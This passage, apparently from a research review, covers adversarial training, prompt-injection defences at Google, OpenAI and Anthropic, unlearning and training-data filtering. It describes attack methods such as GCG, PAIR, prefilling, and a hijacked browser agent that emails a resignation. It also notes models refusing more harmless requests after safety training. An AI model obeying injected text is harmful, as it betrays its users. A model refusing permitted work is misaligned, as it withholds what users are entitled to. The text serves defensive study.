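If the loss were small for every change in S, no permitted attack could fool the model. Mądry and colleagues partly achieved this. Under their strongest attacks, one network still correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, but another correctly classified only 46% of small colour photographs. In an early sign that robustness has drawbacks, they also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

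### Why text makes the search expensive

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a small amount, but text is made of discrete tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which of them will work. It is also unclear what S, the set of allowed attacks, should contain, because a jailbreak can be any text. A low loss on the attacks a developer has found therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on others.

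Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reported that GCG, the automated search for strings that make a model comply, took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. They proposed a faster training method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attacks to improve on instead of starting each search from nothing. At every training step, it picks eight attacks, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. It replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

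The update combines three losses. Two of them apply to the attack x:

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x)) and L_toward = −log p(refusal | x)

The training loss has three terms. The first penalises the model for assigning high probability to the harmful reply the attacker wants. This term is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.1 when it is 0.1. The second term rewards the model for giving a fixed refusal. The third is an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, to keep the model useful.

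Training took 500 steps and 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs). Running a full GCG search for each of the 4,000 attack updates would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, roughly ten times as many.

### What R2D2 gained and lost

R2D2 is now mainly of historical interest, but critics of adversarial training still cite its results. Zou and colleagues found that attacks on R2D2 succeeded 31.7% of the time on average, compared with 76.7% for a Mistral model with ordinary refusal training. The success rate fell from 88.7% to 7.8% for GCG, the attack used to train R2D2, but only from 69.5% to 59.9% for PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues had seen the same pattern and suggested training on several kinds of attack.

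R2D2 also scored lower on MT-Bench, the conversation test, with 6.00 against 7.60 for the refusal-trained Mistral. Adversarial training may explain part of that gap, but some of it must come from how the two models learned to hold a conversation. R2D2 started from a base model and received only supervised fine-tuning, meaning that it learned to imitate example answers, while the other model was Mistral's finished chat model. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Mazeika and colleagues measured 6.0 for R2D2 and only 6.5 for the same Mistral chat model.

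A fairer comparison measures the same model before and after adversarial training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied R2D2 to Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The model's MT-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.633 to 0.569, a loss of about 10%. The loss is 21% in Zou and colleagues' table and 8% in the HarmBench paper. The loss was probably real, but perhaps half as large as the best-known figures suggest.

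### Moving the search inside the model

Sheshadri and colleagues' method, latent adversarial training, avoids searching through text by letting a simulated attacker change the model's activations directly during training. Activations are continuous numbers, so the attacker's task is as easy as it is for researchers working with images.

Divide the model into an early part f, which turns the prompt x into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an answer. The simulated attacker looks for a small change δ that makes a particular harmful answer ỹ likely:

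δ* = argmin_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The limit ε keeps the change small. The attacker minimises here, where Mądry's maximised, because it is aiming for one specific bad answer and not just any error. The developer then trains the model to give the proper answer y in spite of the change:

min_θ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

The team changed the activations at four layers spread through the network, and only for the prompt tokens. It also trained on ordinary conversations to limit side effects.

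The saving in compute was enormous. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while the latent version needed nine times as many. (Measured in GPU-hours, the latent version was about 36 times cheaper than R2D2, a more practical figure because GPUs can do many passes in parallel.)

The results for Llama-3-8B are the clearest published measure of how much capability a model loses through this kind of training, because all three versions come from the same model. The version in the middle column had refusal training. The version in the last column had refusal training plus attacks on its activations, including its first numerical encoding of the prompt.

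| | Original | Refusal training | With attacks on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench (0 to 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Adversarial training on the model's activations lowered its MMLU score by about two and a half points and its other scores by almost nothing. The loss is modest, but honest users get nothing in return. The team could also still jailbreak the model by hand. A change to the activations may not correspond to any text a person could type, so resistance to these simulated attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to real ones.

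The companies' accounts of hardening their products describe attacks written as text, not changes to activations. They also concern a different danger.

### Instructions hidden in a user's email

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an agent that manages someone's inbox may follow an instruction in a stranger's message to forward the user's private mail. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, this attack targets the user.

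Ordinary safety training does little to stop indirect prompt injection. Forwarding an email is an acceptable task, so an agent can't rely on spotting a harmful topic and has to work out whose instruction it is following. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, that even a perfectly safe model could obey an injected instruction because the instruction would look legitimate. They found that an attacker could produce a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

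The report describes how Google built the adversarial training data for Gemini 2.5. The team first generated a wide range of realistic conversations in which an agent used tools such as email and had access to invented private information. It then ran automated attacks on these conversations and kept the thousands of attacks that worked. To get a good answer for each, it added a warning to the model's prompt and collected responses in which the model ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. A separate classifier removed any answers that still followed the attacker's instructions.

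The correct response is therefore to summarise the email as requested, and a refusal would count as a failure. Using the model's own answers also kept the examples close to its usual style, which reduced the risk that training would make it worse at other tasks. Google trained Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

To test the result, the team ran new attacks designed against Gemini 2.5 itself. The attacker tried to extract a passport number through an email tool, which had appeared in training, or a calendar tool, which had not.

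| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language, first method | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Natural language, second method | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over odd strings of tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues summarise as a reduction of approximately 47%. However, the best natural-language attack still worked almost every time on the unfamiliar tool.

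Testing only with old attacks would have made adversarial training look much more effective. On 1,799 prompts with injections designed against Gemini 2.0, attack success fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had stopped at this test.

In testing, a simple warning could also do more than the training. Telling Gemini 2.0 at the end of its prompt not to expose private information cut the calendar attack's success rate from 100% to 10.8%. With Gemini 2.5, the same warning reduced it to 6.2%. But a blanket warning also gets in the way when a user wants the agent to send a passport number to a travel agent. Training can in principle teach the model to distinguish such requests from attacks.

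Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss in Gemini's ordinary work, and say this finding is why Google included their data in Gemini's training mixture. As evidence, they give a public leaderboard score of 1392 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, level with other leading models. They don't compare it with a version of the same model that skipped the adversarial training, so the other improvements between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 could easily hide a small loss. The public evidence therefore shows only that any loss was small enough for the model to stay competitive. Google's decision to include the data is more informative than the score, because Google required only that the data leave Gemini's other abilities intact, not that it improve them.

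### Attackers that learn

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker then revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

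Some of the attacks it discovered led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trained a new version of its Atlas agent on prompt injection attacks and released it to all users. OpenAI's post documents this use in a product but doesn't report attack success rates before or after the training, or performance on ordinary browsing tasks. OpenAI also predicts that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

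In November 2025, Anthropic said it places prompt injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. It also uses classifiers to scan whatever the agent reads. In a test of its browser extension, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8% and 1.9%. The attacker also succeeded 13.8% of the time against the older Sonnet 4 without safeguards, so the newer model was no more resistant by itself.

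Success rates like these depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of work the agent does. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 showed no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them.

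By the summer of 2026 the figures were much lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 system card, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in any of the card's 129 browser scenarios.

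Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a test using attacks from professional red-teamers. Of the attacks that reached Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded without extra safeguards and none succeeded with them. The test also shows how quickly defences become outdated. The best safeguards available in November 2025 had stopped more than four fifths of that month's attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in this test they reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

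Anthropic now keeps a library of attacks found by its automated attackers, by outside testers and through monitoring of real use. It adds each new successful attack to the library and uses it to train later models. This process follows the min-max objective, with the inner search for attacks spread over months and many people.

None of these figures isolates the effect of adversarial training, because each compares successive models that differ in many other ways. But greater capability alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, so developers have to work on resistance to hijacking deliberately. Shi and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to hijack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, at 20.0% against 20.8%.

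### Who gets something for the cost

Adversarial training takes computation and staff time, and at best it leaves benchmark scores unchanged. Customers still have a reason to want it for prompt injection, which attackers can use to steal from them.

Suppose adversarial training makes an agent 0.1% less valuable on every task, one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and the training cuts the attack's chance of success from 100% to 50%. Over 10,000 tasks, the user loses the value of ten tasks and avoids half a successful attack on average. The training is worthwhile if a successful attack does more damage than 20 tasks are worth. When the tasks are email summaries, a stolen passport number or an unwanted bank transfer easily does that much damage.

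Training a model to resist weapons requests protects people other than the user. If the training makes the model more suspicious, it may also refuse the user's harmless requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports this trade-off in cybersecurity-related coding tests, where the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

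Protecting the user from attackers therefore comes close to a capability payoff. An agent that writes the out-of-office reply instead of resigning completes a task that the hijacked agent failed to do. When there is no attack, the agent is no better than before and can even be worse, so benchmarks of ordinary work don't show the gain. For example, an agent that distrusts every instruction in a document will disappoint a user who asks it to work through a colleague's emailed to-do list. Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's two posts about its browser extension reports how often this happens.

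It is easier to show that adversarial training helped companies release products. Anthropic first offered its browser extension as a limited pilot, and said in November 2025 that better robustness was a factor in its decision to open it to more subscribers. When it later made the extension available on every paid plan, it said the defences gave it the confidence to do so. OpenAI also presents hardening as the way to build an agent people can trust in their browsers. Customers would have good reason to avoid either company's product if any web page could take control of it.

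The labs also document this kind of protection more fully. Google has published its attack methods, its recipe for training data and its failures. OpenAI has described its attacker in detail, and Anthropic reports success rates by type of task and number of attempts. Coverage is still patchy, however. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent work for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI published one test with a single score for GPT-5.5. It found no published injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models, despite Google's detailed 2025 report.

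The most detailed accounts of adversarial training against weapons requests and other harmful uses are about R2D2 and latent adversarial training, which researchers tried on small open models. Frontier labs describe their refusal training in much more general terms and have published far more about the classifiers around their models. Secrecy may be part of the reason, as with circuit breakers, and marketing probably matters too. A company can advertise that its agent is ten times harder to hijack than a competitor's, but resistance to weapons requests is a much weaker selling point.

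The imbalance makes adversarial training a weaker counterexample to the strict claim about capability payoffs. Labs have clearly adopted the version that protects their customers, but a defender of the claim can say that those customers got a better product. The version that protects everyone else would be a clearer test. Labs could use much the same methods for it, and may already do so, but outsiders can't count it as evidence until a lab documents the training and what it cost.

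## Removing hazardous knowledge by unlearning or by filtering training data

Refusal training, classifiers and circuit breakers leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep it out of the outputs. A developer could instead try to remove the knowledge after training by unlearning, or try to prevent the model from learning it by filtering the training text. These two methods fail in different ways, and there is much better evidence that labs use filtering than that they use unlearning.

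### A test for hazardous knowledge

Researchers need to measure what a model knows about weapons without publishing instructions for making them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test for this purpose. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to, or forms one component of something dangerous. For example, some concern published research on making existing viruses more transmissible, which is a step towards designing new ones.

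Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model can know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. The team removed 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish and used them as a private check. A small model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

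A flaw in the test affects most of the results below. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Like representation rerouting, it trains one copy of a model while another stays frozen, and compares their activations on hazardous and harmless text. For a token t, let a(t) be the frozen copy's activations at one chosen layer and a′(t) the trained copy's. The two losses are

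L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖a′(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over harmless tokens of ‖a′(t) − a(t)‖²

and training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain. Here u is a random direction that the team picks once and then keeps, c sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and α sets the importance of leaving harmless text alone. Rerouting only requires the activations to leave their old direction, whereas RMU gives them a fixed and meaningless destination.

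Suppose that activations have only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the destination is (6, 8). A hazardous token at (2, 1) has a loss of 4² + 7² = 65. If training moves it to (5, 7), the loss falls to 2. A harmless token might drift from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2), which adds only 0.01 to the retain loss. But the team set α to 1,200 for one of its models, so the drift adds 12 to the total loss, six times the remaining hazardous loss. Training therefore pushes strongly against even small changes to the activations for harmless text.

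An earlier version of the method steered activations to resemble a novice's. The team then found that the direction hardly mattered. The method worked because it made the activations too large for later layers to process.

RMU removed most of the measurable knowledge from three open-weight models:

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
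| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU (all academic subjects) | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Yi-34B lost 89% of its advantage over guessing on the biology questions but only two points on MMLU as a whole. However, it lost much more on some MMLU subjects close to the target. Its score on introductory virology fell to the level of guessing, and its score on computer security almost halved. Its college biology score fell much less, from 88.9% to 84.0%.

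The unlearned models also score well below the 46% achieved by the longest-answer rule. This may mean that RMU damages how a model processes this kind of text rather than cleanly deleting facts.

### The knowledge comes back

The team's own tests against attackers gave mixed results. Linear probes on the activations identified the answers only slightly better than guessing. The automated attack GCG made the original Yi model answer two dangerous prompts in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. But when the team applied RMU to another model and then fine-tuned it on hacking text, its cybersecurity score recovered. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues suspected that it "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

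Fine-tuning an unlearned model on ordinary text is a better test than fine-tuning it on hacking text, which itself teaches hacking. If hazardous knowledge returns after training on unrelated text, it must have been in the weights all along. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data brought unlearned knowledge back. They also applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and then gave it 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. The original model scored 83.2% on WMDP biology. RMU lowered the score to 44.1%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%, reversing 87% of the loss.

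Li and colleagues answered this objection before most of the evidence appeared. They designed RMU for models behind an API, where outsiders can't access the weights. If the developer lets customers fine-tune a model through the API, it can repeat the unlearning before serving the fine-tuned model.

The reply is sound, but it concedes the setting where unlearning would be most valuable, in which the developer doesn't control the API. A developer that does control the API can also run a classifier, so unlearning would be a backup for jailbreaks that get past it. Even as a backup, unlearning has weaknesses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which jailbreaks and rephrased questions recovered unlearned knowledge.

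Other researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to undo by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training. O'Brien and colleagues left the best-known method of this kind, TAR, out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate. In earlier tests, it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

### Filtering the training text

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public account of filtering as a safeguard. Its team came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that trains open models for research. They wanted to know whether a model never trained on text about biological threats would be harder to make dangerous than one trained on such text and then made to forget it.

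Hundreds of millions of documents are too many to check carefully, so the team filtered them in stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on threat-related biology, then ran a simple text search for those terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining set, stayed in without further checks.

The remaining documents could go to a small classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 documents, some of them labelled by experts. It estimated the probability that a document contained hazardous knowledge, and the pipeline removed documents whose probability was above a threshold. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

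The team tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in a final training phase on higher-quality text. The weak filter used the classifier in that final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

Both versions remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier has 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The keyword search alone is even cruder.

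The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing on a version of the biology test that doesn't show the answer options side by side, which makes tricks such as picking the longest answer harder to use. They showed no apparent loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology.

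Filtering had its clearest advantage when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology papers over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models with circuit breakers or other post-training safeguards. When the team fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text instead, circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, as one would expect if they had no hazardous knowledge to recover.

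Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which almost any serious attacker could afford. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They put more weight on the difficulty of finding good training text. They had a ready-made collection of relevant papers, but someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous biology would have to assemble one, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise. That seems a plausible obstacle for a lone novice but less so for a state or a well-funded group.

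Filtering seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing unwanted behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce abuse without any precise information, whereas it learns the details of virology from a small number of documents. They also found that adding false information about biological threats to the training text had no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

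### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in the same month, August 2025. The team compared six ways of detecting text about CBRN weapons and chose a small fine-tuned language model, built in the same way as the company's Constitutional Classifiers, to score the entire pretraining set. It then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

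Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. The post describes this as a 33% reduction relative to guessing, because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary science showed no significant drop.

The absolute change is only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that there was not much to remove. RMU removed a far larger share of Yi-34B's advantage over guessing, but further training can reverse that removal. Chen and colleagues describe their model's size only as "medium" and leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that filtering sacrifices little capability than that it offers much protection.

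### Does filtering still work in larger models?

Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and there are reasons to expect either better or worse results with them. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each example, so they might learn a dangerous skill from the few hazardous documents a filter misses.

The studies so far are more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' other capabilities. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, training on filtered data needed about 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given level in medicine. They also found that filtering still worked when some text was mislabelled, given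 enough pretraining compute.

The same pattern appears in protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences and which biologists use for design work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models with at least 35 million parameters became worse at viral proteins but no worse at others, and restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models.

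Developers may be able to make filtering harder to undo by also training against the unwanted text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and regularly added steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. The added steps use gradient ascent, an old unlearning technique. Its effects are easy to undo when a developer applies it to a finished model, but they appear to last much longer when the developer uses it from the start of training.

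All of these models are small by frontier standards, and two of the three studies are about medicine, a much larger subject than weapons.

### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering forces a choice about every borderline document. Another approach lets the model read everything but confines hazardous knowledge to parts that the developer can cut out afterwards. Shilov and colleagues, all but one of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, call their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Before training, they set aside a small share of the network as removable. The treatment of each document then depends on its label:

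| Training text | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Whole model | Removable part only |
| Labelled harmless | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Whole model |

After training, the developer sets the removable part to zero. The rest of the model has already learned to work without that part, so it loses little capability.

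SGTM has an advantage over filtering when hazardous documents have missing or wrong labels. If a filter misses such a document, the whole model learns from it. With SGTM, the document mostly changes the removable part of the model, where related knowledge is already stored. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones had less of this knowledge leak into the rest of the network.

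Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either a filter for biology articles or a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM made training about 6% less efficient. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, the same as the model trained with the stricter filter. The model trained with the biology-only filter needed 85 million tokens, and the RMU model needed only 13 million.

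SGTM requires training a new model from scratch. Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed REX for existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. REX adds new experts, copied from those that hazardous text activates unusually often. The developer then trains the new experts only on hazardous text and the old ones only on harmless text, so the old ones gradually lose their hazardous knowledge. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

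Deleting the experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than three points. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the WMDP score only from 32.4% to 42.8%, although the same fine-tuning had restored most of the knowledge after RMU.

But in the paper's procedure, the developer does this fine-tuning with the removable experts attached and then removes them again, so any hazardous knowledge that returns can collect in those experts. An attacker who downloads the public version would have to train the model without them. The 42.8% is therefore good evidence that a developer can finish post-training without undoing the removal, but much weaker evidence about how the released model would hold up against deliberate attacks.

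### Which released models are filtered or unlearned?

The best-documented case of filtering is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI says it filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. It had evidently already used those filters on GPT-4o itself, which it served only through an API. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how attackers might misuse gpt-oss, adds that the company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

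OpenAI also simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, even this version didn't reach the High capability level in either area. The result supported the decision to release the model, but it can't show what the filter contributed, because the normal version was also below High and OpenAI didn't report an unfiltered version for comparison.

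The evidence for other models is vaguer. The passage on training data in GPT-5's system card mentions filtering to "mitigate potential risks" and gives sexual material involving minors as an example of what OpenAI tries to exclude, but it doesn't mention weapons. O'Brien and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as one of several documents in which frontier developers, including Meta and the makers of Google's Gemma models, mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content. They add that none of these developers explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Chen and colleagues don't say that Anthropic trained any released Claude model on their filtered data.

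OpenAI therefore filters its training data, with a documented weapons filter on at least two generations of models, and several other labs probably filter theirs in some form. In the published experiments, filtering has no capability payoff and at best leaves scores on ordinary benchmarks unchanged. It is a reasonable counterexample to the strict claim, but a less solid one than classifiers, because the measurements come from research models and the evidence of adoption comes from brief remarks about commercial ones. Filtering may have spread partly because developers already filter training text for quality. A weapons filter fits into the same pipeline, takes under 1% more compute, and adds nothing to the cost of serving the model.

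None of these documents reports a lab using unlearning on a model it released, as the gpt-oss card does for filtering. Li and colleagues demonstrated RMU on open-weight models that other organisations had already released. Shilov and colleagues cite five developers' publications as evidence that labs are adopting filtering, but discuss unlearning only as research and call it brittle. Chen and colleagues give the unreliability of unlearning as a reason to filter instead. A lab could have used unlearning on a commercial model without announcing it, so we can't tell whether any has. If labs have largely passed over unlearning, the better explanation is that the removed knowledge is easy to recover. The lack of a capability payoff is unlikely to be the main reason, because filtering doesn't have one either.

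### What biologists lose

People who study a subject for good reasons are the most likely to notice when a model lacks knowledge of it. Someone developing a vaccine would have little use for a model that guesses at introductory virology, as Yi-34B did after RMU. Filtering can cause similar harm. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, although they could avoid a significant loss by choosing the threshold carefully.

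The loss also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues argue that a model can forget the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at medicine. In cybersecurity, defenders need most of what attackers know. For chemistry, the team included questions in WMDP but didn't attempt unlearning, because it wasn't sure the benefits would outweigh the damage.

After unlearning, the developer still has the original model and can offer it to approved researchers, as Li and colleagues recommend. A developer that filters its training data has no complete model to offer unless it pretrains a second one. Methods like REX are attractive partly because they produce a full model for authorised users and a reduced one for everyone else.

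O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that filters its training data could also give trusted users a model connected to a database of the removed papers. This would probably work, because filtered models can use information they are given. They did well on 1,000 questions the team wrote from biology abstracts when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

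The same ability is a serious weakness when an attacker uses a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search engine could find the material without the model's help. That is a fair answer for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a difficult paper that a novice could find and not understand. Their test can't show whether a model would help with such a paper, because they designed the questions to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract.

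### Choosing a filter before the model exists

A developer can rewrite a classifier after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's, but it has to choose a training-data filter before it can test the model or know how capable the model will be. If the filter removes too little, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch, use unlearning, or rely on other safeguards.

A filter can score well in tests and still fail to remove hazardous knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best detector on Anthropic's artificial examples, scoring 0.96 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire dataset, so the team used it to recheck documents that the small model had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered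 data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They discovered the problem only by pretraining a model, which is very expensive for frontier models.

### Why filtering suits open-weight models

These drawbacks matter less for a developer that plans to publish its weights, because it has few alternatives. Users can run the model without any filter and fine-tune away its refusals. The developer can't ban an account, watch for suspicious requests, or recall the copies if it later finds a flaw. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can "trivially" restore unlearned information once they have the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing post-training defences.

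Filtering gives a developer some protection even after it publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model, because there is no added safeguard for users to remove. To restore the missing knowledge, they have to find the filtered text and train the model on it, or supply it in the prompt each time. The developer has to filter the data only once. The protection may not last, however. Attackers' resources grow, and O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so the knowledge filtered out of one release may soon be available in another developer's unfiltered model.

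## Company safety frameworks and laws as causes of adoption

Weapons classifiers and training-data filters don't make a model more useful, so labs must have had other reasons to adopt them. Company safety frameworks and laws are the easiest reasons to test because both have dates. A promise or a legal duty can explain a safeguard only if the lab knew of it or expected it when it built the safeguard. The timing of the first classifiers against biological weapons fits the frameworks better than the laws.

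### The rule behind Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. ASL-2 was the baseline and included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 added a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

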